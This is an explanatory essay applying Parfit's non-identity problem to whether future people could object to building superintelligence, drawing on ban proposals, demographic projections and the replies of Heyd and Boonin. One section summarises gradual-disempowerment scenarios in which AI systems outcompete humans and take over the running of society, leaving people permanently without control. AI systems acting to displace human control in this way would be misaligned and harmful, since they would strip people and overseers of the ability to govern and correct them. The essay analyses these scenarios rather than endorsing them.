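# The non-identity problem and whether future people can object to superintelligence

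## What is the non-identity problem, and why does it matter to the case against superintelligence?

The non-identity problem is a difficulty in moral philosophy about choices that determine who will exist. Some choices lead to worse lives for people who come later, but those people would never have existed if the choice had been different. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the choice was bad for them, and so hard to explain why it was wrong. The problem belongs to population ethics, which deals with who will live and how many, and most discussions of it use examples about having children, using up resources or changing the climate. It also bears on the current political question of whether governments should prohibit superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

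One prominent call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. More than 71,000 people have signed it. They want development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

Legislators in the United States and Britain have since proposed bans of their own, but neither proposal is law. The American bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, according to Sanders and Casar's public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. When its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled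 Congress. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, and its second reading was due on 13 November. The government does not support it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The reasons that accompany the Statement range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction, but the text doesn't mention future generations separately. Other campaigners do. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November 2026, and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, quotes him: "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can". Like an ordinary moral claim, this assumes that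 there are people to whom we owe something. But it is unclear who those people are if the ones who would live in a world with superintelligence would never have lived in a world without it.

### The argument

The standard treatment of the problem, "The Non-Identity Problem" in philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), begins with the case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start. The effects last throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, who would have had a better start.

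Anyone trying to talk the girl out of it would naturally tell her that having a child now will be worse for her child. Parfit points out that "her child" can mean whichever child she ends up having, and in that sense the advice is true. But once the boy exists, the phrase refers to him, and his only alternative to a bad start in life was never existing. Parfit compares a general who always makes his the winning side. A general can do that by winning battles, but he can also do it without any military skill, by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

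"Future generations" can likewise mean either whoever ends up existing or particular people. A ban on superintelligence might make future generations better off in the first sense, because the people who end up existing would have better lives than those who would have existed without the ban. It does not follow that the ban would make life better for any particular person who would have existed without it.

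The same reasoning applies to whole societies. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A person's existence depends on when their parents conceived them. Had conception come more than a month earlier or later, that person would never have existed.
2. Large policies change the timing of conceptions, and they do so widely enough that, after a century or two, everyone in the community owes their existence to the policy it chose.
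3. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
4. A choice is objectionable only if it is worse for someone who does or will exist.
5. So a large policy that lowers the quality of later lives is not objectionable on that account, provided that those lives are worth living.

The claim about conception is the least controversial of these. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. A delay of seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm, and people can disagree about whether a child from the same egg and another sperm would have been the same person. Parfit avoids that dispute by allowing a margin of a month, after which the egg would be different too. Some philosophers hold that a person could not possibly have grown from any other pair of cells, which Parfit calls the Origin View. The claim about conception doesn't require that view.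 It is only that, if someone's parents had instead conceived a child a year later, that child would in fact have been somebody else. Parfit also notes that none of us would have existed if our parents had married other people.

Policies affect who is born by changing the details of daily life. A change in the economy alters where people work, whom they meet, whom they marry and, even within the same marriages, when they have children. These differences produce others, and the proportion of people who owe their existence to the original choice grows steadily until it includes the whole community. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would still have been born if no one had invented railways and motor cars. A technology that could do nearly all cognitive work better than the best humans would presumably disrupt careers, migration and marriage at least as much as railways did.

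Parfit shows that Premise 3 holds whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit them. If it can, a person with a life worth living has gained from the choice that produced them. If it cannot, perhaps because there is no one for whom non-existence would have been worse, the person has neither gained nor lost. Either way, the choice was not worse for them, which is all the argument requires, so Premise 3 does not need a theory of how to compare existing with not existing.

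That leaves premise 4, the person-affecting principle, which is the argument's main moral assumption. Parfit puts the thought behind it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". This is appealing because moral complaints normally come from somebody, and if an act leaves nobody worse off, it begins to look like a crime without a victim. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*: we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". The encyclopedia's own formulation is looser than premise 4, requiring only that a wrong choice make things worse for someone, harm them, or be otherwise bad for them. The difference matters because much of the later dispute is about whether a choice can be bad for a person without being worse for them than the alternative.

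Premises 1 and 2 imply that the people who live long after a large policy would not have existed without it. By premise 3, the policy was therefore not worse for them, and by premise 4, there is no objection to it on their behalf. The policy might still be worse for people who were already alive when the community adopted it. Parfit thought the argument's conclusion very implausible and took it as a reason to give up premise 4.

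### Three kinds of choice

Whether the non-identity problem arises depends on how a choice affects who will ever live. Parfit sorts choices by whether exactly the same people would live in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number of people would.

In a Same People Choice, the same people will exist whichever option is chosen. Parfit's example is someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child would have existed anyway and would have walked through the wood unharmed, so leaving the glass was worse for that child. The delay makes no difference, and Parfit is scathing about the practice, common in economics, of discounting future harms at a fixed rate per year: at 5 per cent, a single death a year from now outweighs a billion deaths five centuries away. The non-identity problem does not assume that distant people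 matter less, though people sometimes confuse the two ideas. A child born in a century's time can have as strong a complaint as a child alive today, so long as the same child exists in both outcomes.

A Same Number Choice changes who lives but not how many people live. The 14-year-old's decision is a Same Number Choice if she will have one child whether or not she waits. A Different Number Choice changes both. Most large policies are probably Different Number Choices, since anything that affects incomes, health or family life is likely to affect birth rates too. Human extinction would be the extreme case, with billions of possible people in one outcome and nobody in the other. Philosophers tend to begin with Same Number Choices because they are much easier to reason about. When two populations are the same size, it is at least clear what it would mean for one to be worse off than the other.

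### Depletion and the Risky Policy

Parfit's main society-wide example is Depletion, in which a community must decide whether to use up certain resources or conserve them. Compared with conservation, depletion will make the quality of life slightly higher for the next two centuries, but much lower for many centuries after that, because people will have to find substitutes for the depleted resources.

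In one version, Greater Depletion, people living more than two centuries from now have lives about as good as the present generation can expect over the coming century. In the other, Lesser Depletion, they are much better off than people are today, but less well off than the different people who would have lived under conservation. In both versions, everyone's life is worth living.

Suppose the community depletes its resources. Millions of people then live far less well than people could have lived, and it seems obvious that something has gone wrong. But if the community had conserved, people would have had different jobs, met different people and married differently, and after two centuries none of these millions would have existed. So the decision did not leave them worse off, and if causing someone to exist can be a benefit, it benefited them. It also left the earlier generations slightly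 better off. The choice was therefore worse for no one who ever lives, and the community could have worked this out in advance.

Parfit concedes that nobody could predict the effects of two policies in such detail, but replies that similar effects would sometimes be predictable and that the simplicity of the case makes the question clearer. He is surely right about that. The case isolates a large, foreseeable fall in the quality of life that leaves no individual worse off, so we can ask whether such a fall provides any moral reason against the policy. Anyone who thinks it does has to say what the reason is, and whether it is as strong as it would have been if particular people had been made worse off.

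Another case from *Reasons and Persons*, the Risky Policy, is closer to a technological gamble. A community is choosing between two energy policies, both safe for the next few centuries. One would make the standard of living somewhat higher over the next century, but it involves burying nuclear waste that will stay radioactive for thousands of years. The burial sites are in no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries, but there is a risk in the distant future. The community chooses this riskier policy. Many centuries later, after geological changes, an earthquake releases the radiation and kills thousands of people. Parfit adds that the radiation affects only people born after its release, and that it gives them an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about the age of 40. Their lives are still worth living.

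A disease that kills people at 40 is bad for them. Each victim would have been better off without it, and a doctor who found a cure and kept it from them would have harmed them in the ordinary way. The decision to bury the waste is different because, over the centuries, it changed who met whom and who had children when. Without that decision, these people would never have been conceived, so their alternative to dying at 40 was never living at all. Physically, the case is almost the same as that of the glass in the wood, since someone leaves a dangerous object behind and it hurts a stranger much later. The only difference is that the stranger hurt by the glass would have existed anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the Risky Policy with Depletion and climate change as cases of similar structure.

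A decision to build superintelligence could be hard to condemn for the same reasons as the Risky Policy. The gains would begin early and go largely to people now alive. The harm would be uncertain, so the builders could hope it never happens. If it came late, it would fall on people who would not have existed had the builders held back. But the harm might come much sooner than in Parfit's case, where the waste is harmless for centuries. Davies reports that Lake cited an engineer's warning that superintelligent AI could pose an existential threat within this decade. A catastrophe that soon would strike people who already exist, and the non-identity argument does not apply to them.

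### Build or Wait

Suppose a society can build superintelligence now or wait. Under Build, 10 billion future people live at level 40. Under Wait, 10 billion different people live at level 70. The levels measure how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Zero is the point where a life's goods and bads balance, so everyone in the example has a life worth living. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out people who are alive at the time of the decision.

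| | Level under Build | Level under Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 billion who live only if the society builds | 40 | never exist |
| The 10 billion who live only if the society waits | never exist | 70 |

Nobody in either row is worse off under Build than they would otherwise have been. The people in the top row live at 40. If the society had waited, they would never have existed, so they could not have lived at 70 instead. Since 40 is above zero, Build is not worse for them. The people in the bottom row would have done very well under Wait, but they never exist under Build, and the person-affecting principle counts only effects on people who do or will exist.

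The person-affecting principle gives the opposite verdict if the same 10 billion people would live whatever the society decided. Suppose they would live at level 40 under Build and at level 70 under Wait. Build then makes each of them worse off by 30, so there are 10 billion complaints of that size, and the principle implies that the society does serious harm on an enormous scale. In the original case, it implies that the society does nothing objectionable to anyone. Yet the levels and the totals (400 billion against 700 billion) are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the statistics for each outcome could not tell the cases apart.

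Most people who consider the original case will want to say that Build is still the worse choice, and perhaps just as bad as in the version with the same people. They may still be right, but the example rules out the most natural explanation, that the people living at 40 could have had 70.

### The families of reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys a large literature on how to respond to the problem. Some philosophers accept the conclusion that choices such as Depletion are not wrong. Many others adopt an impersonal view, which ranks outcomes by the lives they contain, regardless of who lives them, and some combine it with extra weight for effects on particular people. A different approach maintains that these choices can harm future people, but changes the test for harm. On this approach, causing someone to live below a minimum level is a "threshold harm", whatever the alternative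 was for that person. Defenders of rights-based views argue that a decision can wrong people even if it does not harm them.

Another group argues that the non-identity argument makes a mistake about probabilities, because at the time of the choice any given person's existence is extremely unlikely whichever option is chosen. A few question how the argument identifies "a person", and therefore its claim that no such person ends up worse off. Others find the fault in the motives, attitudes or character of whoever makes the choice, rather than in its consequences. Opponents of superintelligence can also base their objection on the claims of people alive now, whose existence does not depend on the decision.

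## Which people and which outcomes does the argument cover?

The non-identity argument covers only people who would never have existed without the decision and whose lives are worth living. Many of the people superintelligence might harm are already alive, so the argument doesn't cover them. In the worst futures, some people's lives might not be worth living, so it wouldn't cover them either. How much the argument weakens the case against superintelligence therefore depends on when the harm happens and what kind of harm it is.

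### People who would exist either way

Suppose a society decides in mid-2026 whether to build a superintelligence. The world has about 8.30 billion people at that point, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and they exist whatever the society decides. If it builds a superintelligence that ruins their lives, it makes them worse off than they would have been, so each of them has an ordinary complaint. The same is true of children already in the womb, who number nearly 100 million at any moment, given 132.5 million births a year and pregnancies of about nine months.

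Even people who have not yet been conceived may be going to exist whichever choice we make, and they can have an ordinary complaint if that choice harms them. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it later injures a child who would have existed whether or not the litterer had tidied it up. Parfit compares the litterer to someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger, and who is not excused by not knowing who was there. In Parfit's earlier essay *The Further Future*, a landowner leaves a man-trap that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The landowner is to blame even though the child had not been conceived when the trap was left. Parfit also rejects the view that morality covers only people who can help or hurt us in return, which would leave both children with no claim.

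These cases assume that the same child would have existed anyway, but that assumption can fail more easily than it seems. The anthology *Harming Future Persons* includes a version in which someone leaves the glass in the wood, conceives their first child later that evening, and years afterwards that child is badly cut by the glass. Burying the glass would have delayed the rest of the evening by a minute or two, and a different sperm might then have reached the egg. The parent could therefore argue, absurdly, that the child exists only because the glass was left there.

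Very many choices affect who will exist, but Parfit thinks that when nobody can predict the particular effects, we can ignore them and proceed as if the same people would live either way. That seems right for littering, but less obviously right for a decision that would change the daily lives of billions of people.

### How quickly a decision changes who is born

A policy may take a century or two to change the identity of everyone alive, but it starts to change who is born much sooner. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use the example of driving to the supermarket for milk. The drive slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of those people were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.

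In 2026, with 8.3 billion people and 132.5 million births a year, there is roughly one birth for every 23,000 days that people live through. An event that slightly alters one day for 23,000 people will therefore, on average, alter the timing of one conception. MacAskill and Mogensen put the number of days much higher, at 700,000, but the difference hardly matters for a worldwide decision. News that a government had approved or banned superintelligence would travel around the world within hours, and people would stay up late arguing about it, sell shares or reconsider their careers. If the news slightly changed everyone's day, it would affect nearly 12,000 conceptions in the first 24 hours on the higher figure, and all of that day's conceptions, about 363,000, on the lower one.

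Each new child then changes the lives of others. *How fragile was history?*, an online essay, describes this as contagion. A child who behaves slightly differently from the one they replaced slightly changes when the people around them conceive. Sometimes the effect is larger. A different sperm has about an even chance of producing a child of the other sex, and a family that wants a son may stop after two children if one is a boy, so a third is never born. The essay suggests that none of us would be here if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the following morning. Broad trends may change much less, though. The number of births in a year could stay almost the same even if nearly every baby were a different person.

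A small group falls between the people who already exist and those whose existence clearly depends on the decision. Their identity is nearly settled when the society decides. A couple about to conceive that week may still conceive from the same egg, an hour earlier or later. Under Parfit's cautious margin of a month, we cannot assume that their child would be a different person. The group soon stops growing, because conceiving in a particular month is partly luck, and a small disturbance can delay conception to the next month, when the egg is different. About 11 million people are born each month, so even a generous allowance of six months would add only about 66 million people, less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

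Wolf's dissenting view would make this group far larger. *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* argues that our criteria for matching a person in one possible future with a person in another are too vague to support such fine distinctions. On Wolf's coarser account, the same child could have been born impaired or healthy, so the non-identity problem does not arise. This has some appeal for a couple who would have had their first child in the spring either way, though one version of the child might be a girl and the other a boy. The account is much harder to apply to people living two centuries from now. Their parents and grandparents would not have existed in the other future either, so it is unclear which people in that future they could be.

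### Who will be alive when the harm arrives

UN projections show how the share of people born after the decision grows over time. Anyone born after a decision in mid-2026 will be under 10 in mid-2036. The UN age totals in Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) imply about 1.29 billion people of that age, out of a population just short of 9 billion. The population should pass 9 billion by 2037, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). In 2050, the people born since the decision will be under 24. Liu's figures imply about 3.12 billion of them, out of the 9.6 billion people that the Population Institute (2025) reports for that year.

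The calculation for 2100 is rougher. People born before the decision will be 74 or older by then. The UN expects 24 per cent of the population to be at least 65, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change*, and Inter Press Service's *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) gives 9.3 per cent for those aged 80 and over. The share aged 74 or older must lie between the two, probably around 15 per cent. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a total population of 10.2 billion.

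| Year | People alive | Born after mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 9.0 billion | 1.3 billion | 14% |
| 2050 | 9.6 billion | 3.1 billion | 32% |
| 2100 | 10.2 billion | about 8.7 billion | about 85% |

These shares slightly overstate the proportion of identity-dependent people, those who will exist only if the society chooses one particular option, because they include children who were already in the womb at the time of the decision. Leaving those children out lowers the 2036 figure to about 13 per cent. The projections also assume that nothing transforms human life in the meantime. If superintelligence greatly slowed ageing, for example, many more of the people alive today would still be alive in 2100.

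A catastrophe within ten years would therefore fall mainly on people who existed when the society made its decision. If it killed everyone in 2036, about 7.7 billion of the dead would have been born before the decision, and the non-identity argument does not answer their complaint. By contrast, if nuclear waste leaked thousands of years from now, all its victims would be identity-dependent. Whether the argument covers distant victims also depends on which decision harmed them. *The Further Future* contrasts the choice of a risky energy policy with a nuclear technician's choice that leads to a similar catastrophe two centuries later. The technician's choice, as Parfit describes it, does not affect who is born, so its victims can complain in the ordinary way.

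Climate change is an intermediate case. It already harms living people, but much of the damage will come later. Philosophers have often discussed the non-identity problem in this context, and the Intergenerational Justice Review devoted a special issue in 2019 to whether the problem applies to climate change. *Persons in Prospect* imagines people in the twenty-second century who commute on foot and read by candlelight because of our wastefulness. These people would never have been conceived if we had turned down our thermostats and showered less often. In 2100, only about 1.5 billion of the people alive would have been born before mid-2026, and all of them would be in their mid-seventies or older. The non-identity argument applies much less to an objection to an early AI catastrophe than to an objection to the distant effects of carbon emissions.

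The argument still has a disturbing consequence for the youngest victims of such a catastrophe. About 1.2 billion of the people killed in 2036 would be children conceived after the decision. If their short lives were worth living, the argument would imply that the decision was not worse for them. But this applies only to complaints about the original decision. Developing superintelligence would take many decisions over several years, and the group of people who already exist would change from one decision to the next. A child born in 2030 may owe their existence to a government's approval of the project in 2026, but not to a company's choice to release the finished system in 2034, so they have an ordinary complaint against the company.

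Lasting harms are different because people keep being born into them. Liu's figures imply about 110 million births a year even in 2100, when there will be fewer young children than now. At that rate, more than 10 billion people would be born in a century, roughly the number in Build or Wait. A permanent bad outcome beginning in 2036 would at first affect mostly people alive today, but after a century or two, everyone living under it would be identity-dependent.

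### Four outcomes

The table varies the level at which future people live under Build and keeps Wait at 70. It again leaves out everyone alive at the time of the decision.

| What follows from building | Level under Build | Does the argument block a complaint by identity-dependent people? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out before anyone else is born | no future people | There is nobody left to complain |
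| Lives worth living, but poorer or without control over society | 40 | Yes |
| Lives not worth living | −20 | No |
| Good lives | 90 | There is no low quality of life to complain about |

The argument does not apply if building superintelligence causes extinction, because there are then no future people to object. The people who would have lived at level 70 never exist, and no other generation takes their place. Only people who exist before the extinction can complain about it. The lack of later complaints does not make extinction less bad than the other outcomes, since it reflects how complete the disaster is.

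The argument applies directly to lives at level 40, which covers a wider range of futures than "poorer" might suggest. The levels aren't tied to how people live today, so people at 40 might be much better off than we are, as in Lesser Depletion, and still have far worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. Level 40 also includes societies in real hardship, as long as life there is worth living.

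The argument's premise about lives worth living does not cover lives below zero, such as a life at −20. Parfit accepts that some lives are not worth living, although he knows that some people doubt it. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing could have been better for a person with such a life, but either way the bads in that life outweigh the goods, so the builders cannot defend themselves by saying that they gave this person a life worth having.

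Welfare also varies within any real population, so an average of 40 is not enough to show that nobody has a complaint. If one in a hundred of the 10 billion people under Build had lives below zero, the argument would not answer the complaints of those 100 million people, however well everyone else was doing. Some lives would presumably be below zero under Wait too, so the existence of such lives under Build doesn't settle which option is better.

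### Losing control without dying out

The argument fits best where people survive in reasonable comfort but permanently lose the power to decide how their society develops. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. In its scenario, machines outcompete people at economic labour, then at decision-making, art and companionship. Employers, governments and consumers turn to them because they work better or cost less.

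People have influence today partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would have less reason to do so. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but their influence over the state would be weakening at the same time. AI could also give governments far more power over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise and resist.

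Permanent disempowerment is more than heavy dependence on machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective ability to set goals for its future and to change them later. People could lose that ability through a long series of delegations that each seemed sensible on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, under which people must have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A country that lets AI run its power grid would not meet this test if it could take the job back. But a country might well meet it if its parliament still sat and voted but could no longer change anything important, even if its people were prosperous.

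Whether any of this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. One of its examples is Krook's (2025) prediction of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, in which people never challenge the AI systems that come to run society. This is a strong assumption, since people have often resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. But the moral question is what people in this scenario could object to if it happened, and the answer does not depend on how likely the scenario is.

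A society in this condition might not stay comfortable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI replacing human workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources and people would no longer control them. Either outcome could fall outside the row where the argument applies directly, since destitution might make lives not worth living and extinction would leave no future people to object.

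But suppose the comfort lasts. A woman born in 2250 has a pleasant home, good medical care and close friends. She votes in elections, but the winners approve plans that AI systems have drawn up and that no human can properly assess or reverse. She wants her country run differently, but neither she nor anyone she knows will ever be able to change it. Her life is worth living, at level 40. When she learns that people in 2026 could have waited, she may feel that they gave away something that should have been hers. But if they had waited, neither she nor her parents would have been born.

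## Could it be right that future people have no complaint?

Some philosophers accept the argument's conclusion that the woman born in 2250 has no complaint against the people who built superintelligence, however much she dislikes the society they left her. Most philosophers find this hard to believe, but the view is stronger than it may seem, because anyone who thinks she does have a complaint has to give up some ordinary belief, such as that harming people means making them worse off.

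### Heyd: no one to compare

David Heyd, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is the most radical defender of the conclusion. In *Genethics* (1992), he argues that things are good or bad only for beings who can value them, so a world without people would not be worse. He concludes that we should judge decisions about creating people by their effects on those who already exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody owes it to possible children to create them.

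This view depends on the claim that never existing has no value for a person, not even zero, because a person who never exists has no place on the scale of value. Philosophers sometimes do give never existing a value of zero, which makes it worse than a good life and better than a terrible one. Heyd (2009), in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, compares never existing to having no bank account, which is different from having a balance of zero.

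Israel's Supreme Court faced this difficulty in the 1980s, when a boy born with a serious disease sued over negligent genetic counselling his parents had received before he was conceived. Two judges agreed that he could sue, but for incompatible reasons. One compared his life with a healthy life, which he could never have had. The other compared it with non-existence, which is not a condition anyone could be in. Heyd thinks each judge's criticism of the other was correct, and that the boy therefore had no claim.

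If existence and non-existence cannot be compared, how bad a life is makes no difference to whether the person living it can complain about being created. Suppose everyone under Build lives at −20. On Heyd's view, none of those 10 billion people can complain that the builders caused them to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heyd places such choices outside the ordinary categories of right and wrong, so he does not call them permissible either.

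That is very hard to accept, but Heyd makes it easier by criticising the people who choose. Imagine two couples who each knowingly conceive a seriously ill child. The first couple could never have a healthy child, while the second could have had one by waiting a year. We sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second, even though the children are equally ill. Heyd concludes that we are judging the parents' characters. In the same way, we could call a society callous for choosing Build to gain some small convenience, even if it wronged nobody by creating them. Once people exist, though, others can wrong them in all the usual ways.

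Heyd accepts all this mainly because the alternatives seem worse. A purely impersonal view implies a duty to have happy children. Mixed views require weighing a wrong done to one actual person against bad effects on a thousand people whose existence depends on the choice, and Heyd doubts that anyone can explain how to do this. Parfit was still looking for a middle way at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, but *Parfit on the non-identity problem, again* (2014) argues that the search fails and that we must choose a side. This argument depends on the strength of its case against each rival, and Heyd admits that neither side has a knockdown argument.

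### Boonin: a narrower conclusion

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the conclusion only for lives worth living. His 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, centres on a case that Gardner sets out in detail in a review of the same title. A doctor tells a woman called Wilma that if she conceives now, her child will be blind and have a lower quality of life, though one still worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, who can see. Wilma doesn't bother with the pills and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. Boonin argues that Wilma has not made Pebbles worse off, so she has not harmed or wronged her. He concludes that Wilma has done nothing wrong, since she has not wronged anyone else either.

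Boonin does not deny that this sounds implausible, but he argues that every way of avoiding it either commits us to something worse or fails for another reason. For example, some theories that imply Wilma acts wrongly also imply the same of Betty, who can only ever conceive blind children and decides to have one. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) finds it far less plausible that Betty acts wrongly than that Wilma does not.

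He also explains why our intuition about Wilma might mislead us. When someone is badly off because of what another person did, they are usually worse off than they would otherwise have been, so we get used to treating low welfare as a sign of harm. In non-identity cases, people can have low welfare without having been harmed, but that is hard to keep in mind, so we react as if Wilma had blinded a child who could see. It is easy to make the same mistake about Build or Wait, because when we see 40 printed next to 70, it is natural to think that people under Build have lost 30.

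Boonin also argues from two easier choices. If Wilma had to choose between a blind child and no child, it would not be wrong to have the blind child. If she had to choose between a sighted child and no child, it would not be wrong to have none. Boonin infers that it is not wrong to choose the blind child over the sighted one.

This inference is doubtful, and one of Boonin's own later examples suggests why. You don't have to give a stranger a kidney, but if you do, it may be wrong to choose someone whose life will be barely worth living when you could almost as easily choose someone whose life will be far better. So an option can be acceptable when the alternative is doing nothing and still be wrong when something much better is available. The argument is even harder to apply to a whole society, because a society that has no children dies out.

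The conclusion is also hard to limit to lives worth living. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg (2022) imagines that Wilma conceives Dora, who suffers terribly all her life, when she could have waited and had a healthy child. If Dora had never existed, she would have had no level of welfare, so she would not have been better off. Boonin's premises then imply that Wilma does not harm Dora either, and that conceiving her is not wrong.

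Boonin suggested repairing the definition by counting an act as harmful when it gives someone a life not worth living that they would not otherwise have had. Risberg replies that Wilma might otherwise have conceived Dora an hour later, with the same disease. Conceiving Dora would then not count as harm under the repaired definition, although Wilma should still have waited and had the healthy child. Boonin could drop the comparison and say that causing a life not worth living is always a harm. But he would then be using one test of harm for those lives and another for all others, and he would need a reason for drawing the line there. Heyd avoids this difficulty, but only by accepting the conclusion about Dora.

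### Parfit's reply

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) argues that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no one. Boonin agrees that Wilma's choice makes things go much worse overall. Parfit replies that making things go much worse is wrong when an alternative would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. If Wilma would lose nothing that matters by taking the pills, she ought to take them.

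Boonin might answer that avoiding the worse outcome usually requires some sacrifice, and that morality does not always require us to make it. Most of us think it isn't wrong to keep money that could have saved a distant child's life. Parfit treats how much morality can demand as a separate question. He needs only one case in which the better option requires no sacrifice to refute the claim that an act is never wrong in these cases if it is worse for no one.

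Build or Wait is such a case, because it leaves out everyone alive at the time of the decision. Nobody loses anything by waiting, and it leads to lives at 70 instead of 40, so Parfit's principle rules out Build. A real society that waited might have to give up medical treatments for people already alive, and the principle would not settle whether it had to wait. Heyd would not accept the principle, because he denies that things can go worse without going worse for someone. Parfit offers an account of how they can, but Boonin already accepts that they can.

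Boonin rejects a very similar principle in his book. Milano explains in another review of the book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, that Boonin sees no reason to accept the principle except that it solves the non-identity problem. Boonin also fears that it would require us to create extra people whenever their lives would add to total welfare, but Milano says this does not follow.

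His first objection is hard to reconcile with what he says about extinction. Boonin argues that it can be wrong not to save something of great value when saving it would cost little, and that the human species has great value. Letting humanity die out could therefore be wrong even if it wronged nobody. He adds that this does not count against Wilma, because she doesn't destroy anything. But a society that builds superintelligence might destroy something, such as humanity's ability to govern itself. If that ability also has great value, then by Boonin's reasoning the decision that left the woman in 2250 without a say could be wrong, although she would still have no complaint.

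Gardner objects instead that there can be a moral reason against an act even when the act is not wrong. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because you are saving a drowning child, you do the right thing, but the promise was still a reason to go, and you may owe your friend an apology. Likewise, Wilma may have a reason to wait even if she isn't obliged to. Gardner finds the claim that she has no reason to wait even less plausible than the claim that she does nothing wrong by not waiting. Such a reason would matter to a government choosing between large policies, even if it didn't make either policy wrong.

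### Does the intuition survive an explanation?

If Boonin is right about why we condemn choices like Wilma's, we should become less inclined to condemn them once we understand the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think Depletion is wrong. Parfit, for example, knew that Depletion makes nobody worse off and still thought it was wrong.

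There is also some evidence about people who are not professional philosophers. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* reports an online survey that Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues advertised in the magazine Aeon in January 2017. Of the 1,313 people who started it, 763 finished. Half had graduate degrees, 47 per cent had studied philosophy at university and 20 per cent had already read about the non-identity problem, so they were not a typical group.

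Participants chose between two ways of protecting babies from the effects of the Zika virus. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to be born anyway, whereas contraception would let women delay pregnancy and have different children. At first, 52 per cent preferred repellent and 37 per cent preferred contraception. The researchers then explained the non-identity problem and asked again. The average answer moved only from 4.26 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers favoured repellent. When participants explained their answers in their own words, 135 mentioned non-identity, and 116 of those said it had not influenced them.

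After the explanation, participants also judged Depletion and Parfit's case of the 14-year-old girl on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement), with 4 as neutral.

| Statement | Depletion | 14-year-old girl |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is wrong | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| It harms the future people or child | 2.37 | 3.95 |
| They could blame whoever made the choice | 2.11 | 3.74 |

Most participants still objected to Depletion after reading the explanation, but they may not have understood it. They agreed even more strongly that Depletion was harmful than that it was wrong, which is odd if they had accepted that nobody would be worse off. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that participants either misunderstood the problem or had a different idea of harm. The first possibility would help Boonin's case. People who had read about the problem before were also slightly less likely to say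 that Depletion harmed anyone (the correlation was 0.12).

The difference between the two cases is also puzzling, since they have the same basic structure. Many people already have strong views about the environment, and some participants may have been objecting to the harm that depleting resources could do to people alive today, for instance through air pollution.

The survey is therefore only weak evidence against Boonin, and the philosophers are a better counterexample. Even so, an intuition can outlast the mistake that produced it, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. But we can show that the lines are equal by measuring them, and we have no comparable way to show that Depletion is harmless in every way that matters, so Boonin's explanation shows at most that our intuition could be wrong.

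### The same argument against a ban

Suppose we accept anyway that future people have no complaint. This removes an objection to building superintelligence, but it also removes the matching objection to a ban, so it doesn't by itself favour building.

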